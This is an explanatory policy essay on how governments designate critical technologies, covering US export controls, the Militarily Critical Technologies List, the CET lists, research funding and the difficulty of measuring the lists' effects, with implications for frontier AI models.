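# What designating technologies as critical has achieved, and what it implies for frontier AI

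## What designating a technology as critical means

A critical technology is one that a government has officially named as important to its country's security or prosperity. This official naming is called designation. Governments have kept lists of such technologies since 1949, and current lists include artificial intelligence, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum computing. A designation may or may not have legal consequences, and readers can't tell which from the word "critical" alone.

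Two American designations show how widely the legal effects can vary. The *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), from the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy, included foundation models, the large AI models that developers adapt to many tasks. Their inclusion imposed no obligations on developers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

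The American lists do not form one system either. In *Critical Technologies* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted eight programmes for protecting critical technologies, led by four departments. Only two, both export controls, required people who make or trade in listed items to get licences.

### Four uses of a list

The mildest use of a designation is to steer research money. A priority list guides agencies and funders but doesn't oblige private parties to do anything. The best-known American example is the White House list of critical and emerging technologies, or CET list. In 2024 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that agencies "may consult" the list, but warned against reading it as a priority list for policy or funding. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) cut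 the list from 18 areas to 14 and told agencies to give each one a dedicated focus in their research. In both cases, a programme manager in a federal agency can cite the list as a reason to prefer one proposal to another. But the list competes with other documents, since the White House typically sets research budget priorities in a separate annual memorandum, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. AIP found a more concrete use in immigration, where an executive order on AI set out to ease visas for experts in critical and emerging technologies.

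Lists for screening foreign investors do bind private parties, but only those making a deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury leads, investigates foreign acquisitions and can refer one to the president, who can block it. The parties to many deals can choose whether to notify the committee. *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg) notes that lists of "emerging and foundational" technologies would trigger mandatory filings. A start-up halfway through a funding round with a foreign investor might then have to file and wait before it could take the money.

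Anyone who wants to export an item on a control list needs a government licence. On the day a listing takes effect, a manufacturer may have to hold back a shipment it could have sent the day before, and a laboratory may have to keep a design file from a foreign colleague. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement without a list, by writing privately to a single company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes these "is informed" letters as a fairly regular tool against semiconductor exports to China, and one that often precedes public rules.

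Under a secrecy order, the government withholds a patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. The burden falls on the inventor, who can no longer publish and, without a patent, has no right to stop imitators. Classification covers information that the government already treats as its own to protect. Contractors who hold this information must meet federal security standards, and a committee led by the Defense Department decides which foreign governments may see classified military technology.

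A single designation can have several of these consequences. Under Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018, federal agencies must identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817). The Commerce Department must then establish appropriate controls on each one, generally including at least a licence requirement for exports to countries under a US embargo. The State Department must also propose the technology to the international groups that keep shared control lists. Adding a technology to the CET list does not trigger any of these requirements.

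### The terms of export control

Most debate about control lists concerns dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, a machine that cuts turbine blades for airliners can also cut them for fighter jets. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use exports, while the State Department keeps a separate list for arms.

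An exporter first checks whether the rules cover the item, and they usually do. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they apply to nearly everything inside the United States, nearly every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or are made using American technology. Coverage alone does not mean that the exporter needs a licence. To find out whether one is required, the exporter then looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List that describes the item.

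Each entry has a number such as 3A001. The first digit gives one of ten broad categories (3 is electronics), and the letter gives a product group, which BIS defines as A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology, meaning the know-how behind the item. The exporter then checks the entry's reason for control against the destination in a country chart. According to BIS, the list and the chart together determine whether a listed item needs a licence for a given country. The same chip can therefore need a licence for export to one country but not to another. Items that no entry describes are labelled EAR99.

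A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If a company in Ohio shows a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting engineer from India, for example, the law treats that as an export to India. BIS counts a conversation or a visual inspection that reveals the technology as a release. The definition excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot readily read.

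BIS's rules also do not cover published information and software, the results of fundamental research, the content of university catalogue courses, or patents on inventions that are not under a secrecy order. A control list therefore covers only knowledge that its holders have kept private, and a researcher can keep a result out of the controls by publishing it early enough.

Foreign availability, a target country's ability to get a comparable item elsewhere, limits what a control can achieve. Where it exists, the control costs the exporter a sale and denies the buyer little. Section 1758 therefore requires agencies to consider how a technology is developing abroad before they list it. If the international groups have not adopted an American proposal within three years, officials may reconsider whether national security justifies a unilateral American control. An office at BIS assesses foreign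 availability using intelligence and trade data, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*.

### The terms of AI models

These rules were developed for machines and blueprints, and AI models fit them awkwardly. A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are the part most like a blueprint, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights. On a plain reading, the exclusion for published software exempts these open-weight models from the export rules.

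Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an online service. As Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* puts it, "What crosses borders is access to capability rather than possession of technology". Whether that counts as an export is an open legal question. In a 2009 opinion, described in Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, BIS told cloud companies that they were not the exporter when a customer used their computers to create controlled technology and download it. The line between access and possession is also blurred by distillation, in which a customer puts a very large number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that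 this risk makes access equivalent to release. It finds the argument weak because BIS leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though people can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it.

Since 19 November 2026, US regulations have required data centres to have a licence for advanced chips that they use to supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

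Lawmakers who want to list models also need a way to describe them. One option is a compute threshold, which covers every model whose training compute exceeds a set amount. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers can estimate it before training begins, which is convenient for regulators, but it is indirect evidence of what the finished model can do. The alternative is a capability test, which covers models based on their performance in an evaluation. This is closer to the real concern, but it requires a model to test.

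### A short timeline

American dual-use controls rested for decades on a 1979 act that presidents later kept going under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act repealed most of it and, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains, gave the controls a permanent legal basis.

| Year | Event | Kind of designation |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | The United States and its allies set up CoCom to coordinate export controls against the Soviet bloc | Control list shared between states |
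| 1979 | Congress passes the Export Administration Act | Legal basis for national control lists |
| 1990s | A White House panel issues reports on national critical technologies | Priority list |
| 1996 | The Wassenaar Arrangement takes over from CoCom | Control lists by consensus, licences by each member |
| 2018 | Congress passes the Export Control Reform Act, including Section 1758 | Legal basis for control lists, with a duty to add emerging technologies |
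| 2020 | The White House issues the first CET list, with updates in 2022, 2024 and 2026 | Priority list |
| 2026 | The Commerce Department requires a licence for two AI models on 12 June | Control by letter to one company |

The department lifted the 2026 controls on 30 June, after 18 days, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). A January 2025 rule would have given model weights their own entry on the control list, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

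### How to tell what a list achieved

A list can be judged by its effects on investment, secrecy and the spread of technology. The effect on investment is how much research budgets, private capital and company sales in the field rise or fall because of the designation. The effect on secrecy is how much knowledge researchers and firms stop sharing. For the spread of technology to others, a useful measure is often how long a control delayed a rival. Congress addressed two of these outcomes in Section 1758, which requires agencies to consider how controls affect development at home and how well they limit proliferation abroad.

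Requests for metrics have led to little measurement. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* examined the Pentagon's own list of critical programmes and technologies and recommended that the department develop metrics for its protection measures, but it had none as of November 2024. The White House strategy credits a research-security memorandum from President Trump's first term with making American research more secure, but gives no figures to support this.

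Comparing a field before and after its listing is misleading, because officials tend to list a technology after it has already attracted investment and rivals. Investment would have grown anyway, so the comparison overstates the effect of the listing. It can also understate the effect of controls on the spread of technology. If officials impose a control when a rival is a year from mastering a technology, and the rival masters it in two, the control looks like a failure even though it delayed the rival by a year.

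A comparison group helps. The researcher finds a similar field that officials did not list and subtracts its change from the change in the listed field:

effect = (listed after − listed before) − (unlisted after − unlisted before)

Suppose two hypothetical fields each attract $10 billion a year, and officials list one of them as critical. Two years later, the listed field attracts $16 billion and the other $14 billion. The list's estimated effect is $6 billion if we compare the listed field before and after, but $2 billion if we compare the two fields. Even the smaller estimate depends on the assumption that both fields would otherwise have grown equally and that the list didn't affect the unlisted field. If each field would have reached $15 billion without the list, and the list led investors to move $1 billion from one to the other, then total investment hasn't changed. The comparison between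 fields counts that $1 billion twice, as a gain for the listed field and a loss for the other. This is a real risk with priority lists, because their purpose is to move money between fields.

Sudden rule changes offer another way to study the effects of controls, since nobody has had time to prepare. When firms expect a rule, they ship early or stockpile, so part of the later fall in exports reflects that rush. Section 1758 gives everyone this warning by requiring a notice and comment period. An "is informed" letter makes a better experiment in that respect because it comes without notice. But officials don't choose recipients at random, and they keep the letters confidential, so outsiders may not know there was anything to study. The June 2026 letter did become public, but 18 days is too short to show much about investment or the spread of technology.

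Removals from a list can also be informative. If a control was holding back sales, they should recover once it is lifted. But officials often have reason to drop a control when the item has become easy to buy elsewhere, and by then the control may have had little effect. Removals from priority lists are also hard to interpret. Batteries, renewable power and gas turbine engines were on the 2024 CET list but not the 2026 one, and between the two lists the presidency changed hands and federal energy policy changed with it. A fall in research funding for batteries after 2026 would be weak evidence of the list's effect unless researchers could separate that effect from the effect of energy policy, perhaps by looking at gas turbines, which the policy change affected less directly.

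## How technologies get onto lists, and how lists go out of date

Gas turbine engines, which power most airliners and fighter jets, came off the CET list in 2026. A Pentagon task force trying to work out which technologies export controls should protect picked jet engines as one of four industries to study in 1976, and in 2021 two political scientists used them as a model case of a strategic technology. Officials have never had an agreed test for what belongs on a list, so it is hard to say whether dropping the engines was a mistake.

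### Tests for what is critical

Fred Bucy, an executive at Texas Instruments, chaired the 1976 task force for the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. According to the board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), known as the Bucy report, officials were spending too much time on applications to sell finished products. A communist country could use an American instrument it bought, but its engineers could rarely learn how to make the next one by taking it apart. Design and manufacturing know-how added far more to a country's capability, and no government could take it back once a company had taught it.

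The task force ranked 17 ways in which technology passes between countries. "Turnkey" factories, which a foreign company builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, along with licences that include extensive teaching, and trade exhibits ranked lowest. The report recommended concentrating on three kinds of export: detailed design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment, and products that come with sophisticated instruction in their use or maintenance. A keystone machine is the one special item that completes a production line of otherwise general-purpose equipment. The report said most other products could be approved quickly unless they had a significant military use in themselves.

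The task force would also refuse an export that gave the buyer a revolutionary jump. If the buyer was already progressing toward the same technology, the gap would narrow whatever officials did, so they had to weigh what the buyer would gain now against what it would soon have anyway.

These claims rested on the judgement of four subcommittees, made up mostly of executives from aerospace, instrument and semiconductor companies. Those companies stood to gain from freer product sales, but their executives also knew better than anyone how engineers learn to build products such as jet engines. The subcommittees also reached similar conclusions separately. The report called the government's control list "still too long" but did not offer a full replacement, although the Pentagon had asked it to identify every area that needed maximum protection.

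Bucy's test is based on what a rival would gain from an export, so it suits a control list but is less help to an official deciding what to fund. The question of what to fund became pressing in the late 1980s, when Japanese companies overtook American ones in several fields and American agencies, academics and trade associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that a National Critical Technologies Panel set up in 1990 gave no criteria for "critical" and left the judgement to its 13 members.

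In *What is a Critical Technology?*, a draft paper for the research institute RAND, Bimber and Popper (1994) set out to give the term a more meaningful interpretation. NNCTA, a network of American researchers who assess critical technologies, later cited their paper among others when it concluded that lists had often done little more than reflect stakeholder interests. Officials did try to do better in a White House report from the mid-1990s, which included a test of whether private companies would invest too little without federal support. A technology could pass because the research was too risky or too slow to pay back, or because no single company could expect to recover its costs.

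Ding and Dafoe build a similar idea into a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the technology's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or risk to the country that the companies or military services making the decisions don't fully take into account. Nationalisation is how much that benefit or risk falls on one country and not on its rivals. Because the formula multiplies the factors, a technology that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic.

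Aircraft engines, for example, are important to both air forces and airlines. The externality comes from high research costs and a steep learning curve. A newcomer may lose money for years, so private companies will invest less than the country would want. The advantage also stays largely at home because the know-how builds up inside the established firms, and Chinese manufacturers still lagged behind them despite government support. If each factor is scored as 0 or 1, engines score 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, while an infantry machine gun scores 1 × 0 × 0 = 0. Soldiers need the gun, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it doesn't need attention from the top of government.

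Engines illustrate what Ding and Dafoe call the cumulative logic, where early leads are hard to overtake. An infrastructure logic applies to technologies such as railways, whose benefits spread across the economy. A dependency logic applies when a rival could cut off supply. In the First World War, for example, Britain's blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, a raw material for explosives. These problems need different remedies, because an export control may protect a lead in engines but doesn't help a country that can't get nitrates.

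The formula reveals some mistakes of the Japan years. In 1986 the United States treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many of these tools were standard models that several countries made, and the limits held back new European suppliers that were starting to reduce American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, the Pentagon judged technologies in its critical technology plans by what they added to weapons, and it overlooked rayon. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced it was closing, and defence officials discovered that it was the only maker of a rayon fibre they needed for missiles and rockets.

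Hindsight makes such cases easy to find, and Ding and Dafoe say the cases illustrate their framework but do not prove it. They also give no units for the three factors, so two officials could agree on the formula and still score biotechnology differently. They find that all three logics apply to AI. They consider the infrastructure logic the most important, because AI could improve so many industries, but find that policymakers have given disproportionate attention to dependency, and to chips in particular.

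### The Militarily Critical Technologies List

Congress adopted much of the Bucy report in the Export Administration Act of 1979. The act required the Pentagon to list technologies that would permit a significant advance in another country's military systems if American companies exported them. Officials had to consider four factors. Three repeated the report's categories almost word for word, and the fourth was equipment that would reveal how an American weapon is designed and made. The Commerce Department was supposed to incorporate the Pentagon's list into its own control list, so Congress wanted entries specific enough to guide licensing decisions.

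The Pentagon published the first Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980. It had no legal force of its own. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, maintained it under contract and divided it into 20 sections, from aeronautics to weapons effects. Working groups of experts from government, industry and universities wrote a datasheet for each technology, giving the values at which it became militarily critical. The list eventually ran to more than 500 datasheets.

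The experts were volunteers, and GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) reported that some took part only informally and others were too busy to take part at all. One chairman defined "militarily critical" for the group, while others left each member to interpret it. Twenty offices in the Pentagon and the armed services were then supposed to check the drafts. Eight told the auditors they lacked the expertise, and five received the updates but never commented. Programme officials counted no reply within 30 days as agreement and took the scarcity of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

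Nine of the 20 sections, including those on weapons, communications and biological warfare, had not changed since 1996, although the goal was to update every section at least once every four years. The chair of the electronics group acknowledged that the list still included microprocessors at performance levels that the Commerce Department had stopped controlling. Licensing officials found the list too broad and too old to use. The complaint that it was too broad dated from 1982, when the list was two years old, so the lack of updates can't fully explain its problems. In 1996 the Air Force had told its staff not to use the list for export decisions and to treat it at most as a kind of dictionary.

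The Pentagon then made a serious attempt to rescue the list. It doubled the programme's budget to $4 million in fiscal 2007. In 2008 it ordered updates every two years and told the Defense Technology Security Administration, the office that handles its side of export licensing, to consult the list. The working groups updated most sections in 2009.

None of this persuaded licensing officials to use the list again. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) found that the Defense Technology Security Administration still ignored the list, despite instructions to use it, and relied on about 50 of its own engineers and their industry contacts. By then the effort to rescue the list had ended. The Department of Defense budget document *USD (A&T) Critical Technology Support* shows that funding fell from $4.3 million in fiscal 2011 to $1.4 million in 2012, with $0.8 million requested for 2013.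 The programme took the public version offline in March 2011, stopped regular updates that year and disbanded the working groups.

Commerce and State Department officials told GAO that losing the list had not impeded their licensing work. They were defending their own practice of asking engineers for informal advice, which a programme official criticised because it leaves no record and may not produce the same answer twice. But they had avoided the list for three decades while it was available, which is stronger evidence that they did not need it than their statements to GAO.

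Other users did miss the list. The Defense Security Service, which tracks foreign attempts to steal American technology, sorted its cases by the list's headings and didn't mind that they were broad. It planned to write a replacement, which would take resources from its other work. Engineers who protect weapons against tampering had also built the list into their software. They wanted more precise entries but said that a list that detailed would have to be classified. Commerce officials said much the same about licensing, where a list the Pentagon could publish would be too vague to use and few exporters would be allowed to read a precise one.

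Congress repealed the requirement for the list in the defence act for fiscal 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled its instruction on the subject in 2019. The same act called for a new list of critical programmes and technologies, which the Pentagon keeps classified. Under its new process, the Pentagon asks each part of the department to identify exactly which elements of these need protection. GAO reported that by August 2020 only the Joint Staff and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds high-risk military research, had submitted their priorities and finished that analysis.

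### Section 1758, step by step

Section 1758 of the same defence act gave the Commerce Department a task much like the Pentagon's old one, but also required it to impose controls. In November 2018 BIS asked the public how to identify emerging technologies and listed 14 categories for discussion, including biotechnology, quantum technology, robotics, and AI and machine learning. The AI category mentioned neural networks, computer vision and speech processing, which were already in ordinary phones. That was acceptable in a request for comments, but it would not have worked as a control because exporters have to be able to tell whether a particular product needs a licence.

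Narrowing the categories took time. In January 2020 BIS imposed a licence requirement on one kind of AI software, which trains a neural network to pick out objects in satellite images and other geospatial data. The rule covered only software that performed a specific set of steps, and exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS had gone from a very broad category to one product that a company could recognise from its description. Most other new controls in those years implemented decisions that Wassenaar Arrangement members had already agreed.

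BIS did not turn to "foundational" technologies until August 2020, when it again asked the public to help define the term. The delay also affected investment screening. Ding and Dafoe point out that the Treasury had begun scrutinizing foreign investment in "critical technologies" more closely in October 2018, and that this category already included emerging and foundational technologies, which nobody had defined.

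In May 2022, in a proposal to control four marine toxins, BIS said it would stop classifying technologies as emerging or foundational and would call them all "Section 1758 technologies". It explained that trying to sort them had delayed controls. The distinction had little legal importance, because the law prescribes the same treatment for both. The change did not solve the harder problem of describing each item precisely enough to license it.

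### Why lists grow and entries stay

A designation can bring money and attention, and the people who know a field well enough to nominate it often work in it. A loose definition gives officials little reason to reject their nominations. If the only test is whether a technology matters to national security, almost any advanced technology will pass. A separate series of Pentagon studies, finished in 2005, used its own definition and identified more than 1,400 critical technologies, according to GAO. The studies suggested considering some of them for the Militarily Critical Technologies List.

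Removing an entry takes more effort than leaving it alone. The working groups started from the previous edition, so an old entry stayed unless somebody argued against it. Reviewers didn't learn what had changed since the last version. An official who removes a technology may also be blamed if a rival later uses it in a missile, whereas nobody is likely to complain about a pointless entry that stays on the list.

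Control lists face more pressure to drop technologies, because each entry costs exporters sales and gives them a reason to lobby. That probably helps explain why the Commerce Department stopped controlling microprocessors that the Pentagon still listed. The Pentagon's listing did not require exporters to get a licence, so the chip companies had little reason to fight it.

Very broad entries hardly go out of date. SSTI, an American organisation that follows science and technology policy, noted that a later RAND assessment used the same categories as the first assessment in 1991. These included software, materials and advanced manufacturing, which could still be headings on a list published this year.

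### The four CET lists

Each White House list has had fewer areas than the one before, but the lists' descriptions of AI have become longer.

| List | Areas | How it describes AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 20 | A heading with no further detail |
| February 2022 | 19 | Seven subfields, including machine learning and safe or secure AI |
| February 2024 | 18 | Adds foundation models, generative AI and techniques for AI safety |
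| August 2026 | 14 | Joined with autonomy, in 12 subfields that include foundation models, interpretability and control |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The 2026 entry also covers swarms, autonomous command and control, and ways to identify AI agents. Elsewhere in its strategy, the White House calls AI, biotechnology and quantum technology potentially transformative, and suggests that artificial general intelligence could bring fundamentally new threats.

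The appendix to the 2026 list has 14 headings (some press reports said 15 areas), with 87 subfields beneath them. The strategy calls this a narrower focus than listing everything important to national security, but the subfields still range from particle beams to secure operating systems for consumers, and the strategy describes them as only illustrations. Its definition of critical and emerging technologies covers those that "are or may become critically important", so officials cannot use it to rule anything out.

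Rearrangement accounts for three of the four areas lost in the latest reduction. Manufacturing and materials had separate headings in 2024 and now share one, as do AI and autonomous systems. Human-machine interfaces lost their heading, but brain-computer interfaces are now listed under computing. Nuclear energy is the only part of clean energy still listed, and batteries and renewable power were dropped. Distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, had their own heading in 2020 and are now a subfield.

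The fourth was gas turbine engines, the only 2024 area to disappear without a successor. The strategy gives no reason for leaving them out, even though it still counts air superiority among its military priorities.

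## Priority lists and research funding

Taking gas turbines off the CET list did not cancel any engine research. A priority list has no budget of its own, so several groups of officials have to act on it before a laboratory gets any money.

### From a list to a grant

In the United States, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) oversees the list and signs the annual memorandum on research priorities, which guides agencies' budget requests. Congress then decides how much each agency can spend, and an agency can run a programme and choose among applicants only after that. With a tax credit, no agency has to choose among applicants. Once Congress has written a technology into the tax code, any company that does the qualifying work can claim the credit.

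Congress is most often where a listed priority fails to get funded. It handles research money in two stages. An authorisation sets out what an agency should do and how much it may receive. An appropriation then provides the money, which can be far less. OSTP is too small to make up the difference. The House Science Committee (2026) put its budget at about $8 million a year and its staff at roughly 33.

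Moving from a priority list to funding is also slow. The August 2026 strategy accompanies budget guidance for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. In mid-November 2026, Congress had not yet settled the budget for fiscal 2027. McKenzie (2026) reports in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* that Senate appropriators, unlike their House counterparts, proposed modest increases for science at NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Members of both chambers could consult the same list of critical technologies, but it did not specify funding amounts.

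### The lists of the 1990s

Congress wanted the lists of the 1990s to guide spending. *What's Next for Technology Policy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Senator Jeff Bingaman insisted in 1989 on a White House list of technologies that deserved federal investment. The law that followed required a national report every two years, naming no more than 30 technologies, and a separate Pentagon plan every year. The Commerce Department also wrote a list.

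By May 1991 there was a national list of 22 technologies, a Pentagon list of 21 and a Commerce list of 12. GAO's *Foreign Technology* (1992) reports that the people who drew them up said they had considered foreign progress very informally, relying on briefings, in-house experts and conversations among themselves. The Congressional Research Service (1991) compared six of the competing lists for Congress, three of them from outside the government.

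The National Academy of Engineering's *Technology Policy and Critical Technologies* (1991) reviewed the lists of critical technologies and found some entries too broad to guide funding. Trying to lead in every listed technology would mean trying to lead in everything. The lists also said little about how much new money the technologies needed or who should provide it.

The Pentagon's list is the best test of the three, because officials published spending figures with it. The Department of Defense (1991) planned to spend about $3.9 billion on its 21 technologies in fiscal 1992, or 35% of its technology development budget, and expected the share to reach about 40% by 1997. Officials attributed the increase to management attention. If they were right, the list moved money toward the technologies on it while the wider defence research budget was shrinking.

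GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (1992) gave reasons to doubt the funding figures. The Pentagon did not divide its budget by critical technology, so the armed services had to estimate how much of each programme belonged under each heading. Four organisations made their estimates from the 1990 plan and two from a draft of the 1991 plan, which had different entries. When GAO recommended better tracking, Pentagon officials disagreed. They said critical technologies "are not aligned with budgets" and that the figures did not have to be precise.

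GAO also found that in fiscal 1991 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency put 84% of its science and technology money into listed technologies, compared with 37% for the Army. The agency had been funding computing and electronics for decades, and those fields took up much of the list, so its higher share does not show that it followed the list more faithfully.

The office in charge of missile defence planned to spend $355 million on passive sensors, which detect targets without sending out a signal, and $70 million on studying how weather and other natural conditions affect weapons. After Congress cut the office's budget and changed its direction, spending on the sensors fell to $139 million and spending on natural conditions rose to $185 million. Both were designated critical technologies, so the designation can't explain why one gained funding and the other lost it.

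Research on critical technologies could also be funded without a new appropriation. Defence contractors run their own research programmes and recover part of the cost through their government contracts. GAO's *Investment in Critical Technologies* describes a 1990 law that required the Pentagon to revise its rules on these costs to encourage several kinds of work, including research on critical technologies. In a GAO survey, 92 contractors reported spending $2.9 billion on the goals in the Pentagon's plan, almost half of what they spent on their own research and on preparing bids.

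This effect may be smaller than it sounds, because contractors have every reason to study what the Pentagon wants to buy, whether or not it is on a list. The survey covered a single year, so it can't show a change. The total also depended on how strictly companies counted, and a broader category makes a list look more influential even if the research stays the same. Companies reported spending $827 million on jet engines and similar propulsion, but only $516 million when GAO asked about work on the plan's specific goals.

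By 1995 the order had partly reversed, and officials were using budget guidance to choose the list. Under the rules in the White House's *National Critical Technologies Report* (1995), a technology could qualify by supporting a goal in the previous year's budget memorandum. Agreement between the list and the guidance is therefore not evidence of the list's influence.

The report also covered too much to set priorities. Its 27 areas ranged from avionics to agriculture and food. Its White House chapter, *Federal Government Activities*, started with about $70 billion of federal research and development, then subtracted most basic research, about $14 billion, and another $26 billion for military work too closely tied to particular weapons. It counted the remaining sum, at least $30 billion and more than two-fifths of the total, as the core of critical-technology research.

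OSTP's director, John Gibbons, used the report to defend existing programmes. According to AIP's *New Report Provides Praise But Caution for U.S. Competitive Position* (1995), he called the report one of the best arguments for continued federal support of dual-use research, which the new leaders of Congress wanted to cut. The report rated the United States as level with or ahead of Europe and Japan in all 27 areas but warned that many US leads were shrinking. A successful defence of this kind is hard to see in a budget, because it leaves funding unchanged.

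The Technology Reinvestment Project, which paid for dual-use technology, was one programme that needed defending. According to the Congressional Budget Office, $95.2 million of its $480.7 million in fiscal 1993 funding was for "defense dual-use critical technology partnerships". This is about as close as an American appropriation came to a critical technologies list, but the name of a budget line doesn't show that any particular technology received money because officials had listed it.

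Laser Focus World's *Dual-use technology is still big business* reports that Senator Ted Stevens and other critics called the project a waste of defence money, and that the Pentagon replaced it with two smaller programmes tied more closely to military needs. There is no good record of what the project achieved. The Potomac Institute collected statistics on the projects within it but warned that they could not support a real measure of success or failure.

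The most direct financial result of the lists may have been funding for an institute to help write them. The Department of Justice's *Funding for the Critical Technologies Institute* confirmed that the Pentagon could pass some of its 1991 appropriation to NSF to support the institute, which later assisted with the 1995 report.

Popper and Wagner (2003) reviewed the whole effort in *Identifying critical technologies in the United States* and asked why it had struggled to hold officials' attention. Both worked at RAND, which had helped write the later reports, so they had little reason to play down the reports' influence. Drawing on their review, the National Academies' *Understanding Trends in Science and Technology Critical to US Prosperity* concluded that the national reports did not appear to have formally affected federal technology policy. People involved in the reports said that federal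 agencies and state governments had based policy on them, which is plausible, but the reports led to no large multi-agency programme. The National Nanotechnology Initiative was a programme of that kind, and OSTP began the discussions that led to it around the time of the last report, in 1998, but nanotechnology was not a focus of that report. Congress then dropped the reporting requirement.

### The key technology areas of 2022

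The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave a priority list a better chance of influencing research funding. Congress named ten key technology areas, including AI, biotechnology and quantum science, and told NSF to review them every year. It also created the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) within NSF to work on them. The act authorised $20 billion for TIP over five years and another $61 billion for the rest of NSF.

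Most of the money never came. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Untold Story of the CHIPS and Science Act* found that NSF was $6.5 billion short of the act's targets in fiscal 2024 and again in 2025. Widder's *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) quotes a long-standing advocate for the agency complaining that authorisation bills gave it obligations but "never sent the money".

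Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that TIP's budget still grew, from $618 million in fiscal 2024 to $901 million in 2026. NSF's research account stayed at $7.18 billion, so the increase had to come from elsewhere in the agency. The six older research directorates lost a combined $860 million. Biology's budget fell by 27% and engineering's by 17%, although Congress had said that no directorate should be cut by more than 5%.

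These figures show how badly comparing listed and unlisted fields can mislead. TIP gained $283 million and the older directorates lost $860 million, so subtracting one change from the other gives an apparent effect of $1.14 billion, even though the total account did not grow. TIP's gain was only about a third of the older directorates' loss. Most of the rest went to other parts of NSF, such as polar programmes and running costs.

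It is unclear whether the listed technologies benefited overall. The older directorates fund biotechnology, materials science and AI research, and all six, including computing, fell below the funding floor Congress had set. Within TIP, 41% of the fiscal 2025 budget went to small businesses under a statutory requirement based on company size, not technology. Because Congress created the list and the directorate in the same act, nobody can separate the effect of naming ten technologies from the effect of giving them an office with its own staff and budget line.

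Semiconductors did much better under the same law. In the act itself, Congress appropriated $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research (GAO, 2026). Semiconductors were on the CET list by then, but so were many technologies that got nothing from this part of the act. GAO points to a global chip shortage that had exposed weaknesses in the supply chain, and that shortage explains the funding better than the designation does.

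Overlap between lists makes it even harder to credit any one of them with research funding, and no large American research appropriation can be traced to a priority list alone. NNCTA's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* compares the 2022 CET list with the Pentagon's 2023 list and the ten areas in the CHIPS and Science Act. Of the 18 rows in its comparison, 11 overlapped significantly. AI appeared on all three lists, so proponents of a new AI programme could cite any of them.

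### What the 2026 strategy adds

In August 2026 the White House gave agencies more specific instructions about money than it had with earlier CET lists. It told them to set up faster ways of funding research and to increase scholarships and fellowships in the listed areas. It also told them to partner with companies in the early and middle stages of development and to prioritize listed technologies. In later stages, they were usually to leave more of the work to the private sector and act as a customer.

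The strategy also proposes moving research money between programmes during a budget year. This could let officials fund research on a listed technology much sooner, since they wouldn't have to wait for the next round of appropriations. But the White House says it will work with Congress to get this flexibility and calls congressional support essential. OSTP and the National Security Council also plan to coordinate a more detailed strategy for each technology, which might finally give budget officials enough detail to estimate costs.

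Some uses of the list cost almost nothing. *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024) reports that the visa provisions in President Biden's executive order on AI took their definition of critical fields from the CET list. This gave the list a practical use, because officials handling applications need to know which fields count. But the link depended on the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The 2026 strategy again calls for attracting leading foreign researchers in critical fields, using agencies' existing legal powers.

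### Made in China 2025

China backed its list with more money. In 2015 the government announced Made in China 2025, a plan that named industries in which it wanted Chinese companies to catch up with foreign ones. Annual direct government subsidies to companies on China's stock exchanges, which have had to disclose them since 2007, rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018.

*Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?* (Branstetter and Li, 2022) uses the disclosures to compare how subsidies, research spending, patents, productivity and profits changed after the plan began, at companies it targeted and at other listed companies. Nobody has managed a similar comparison for the American lists.

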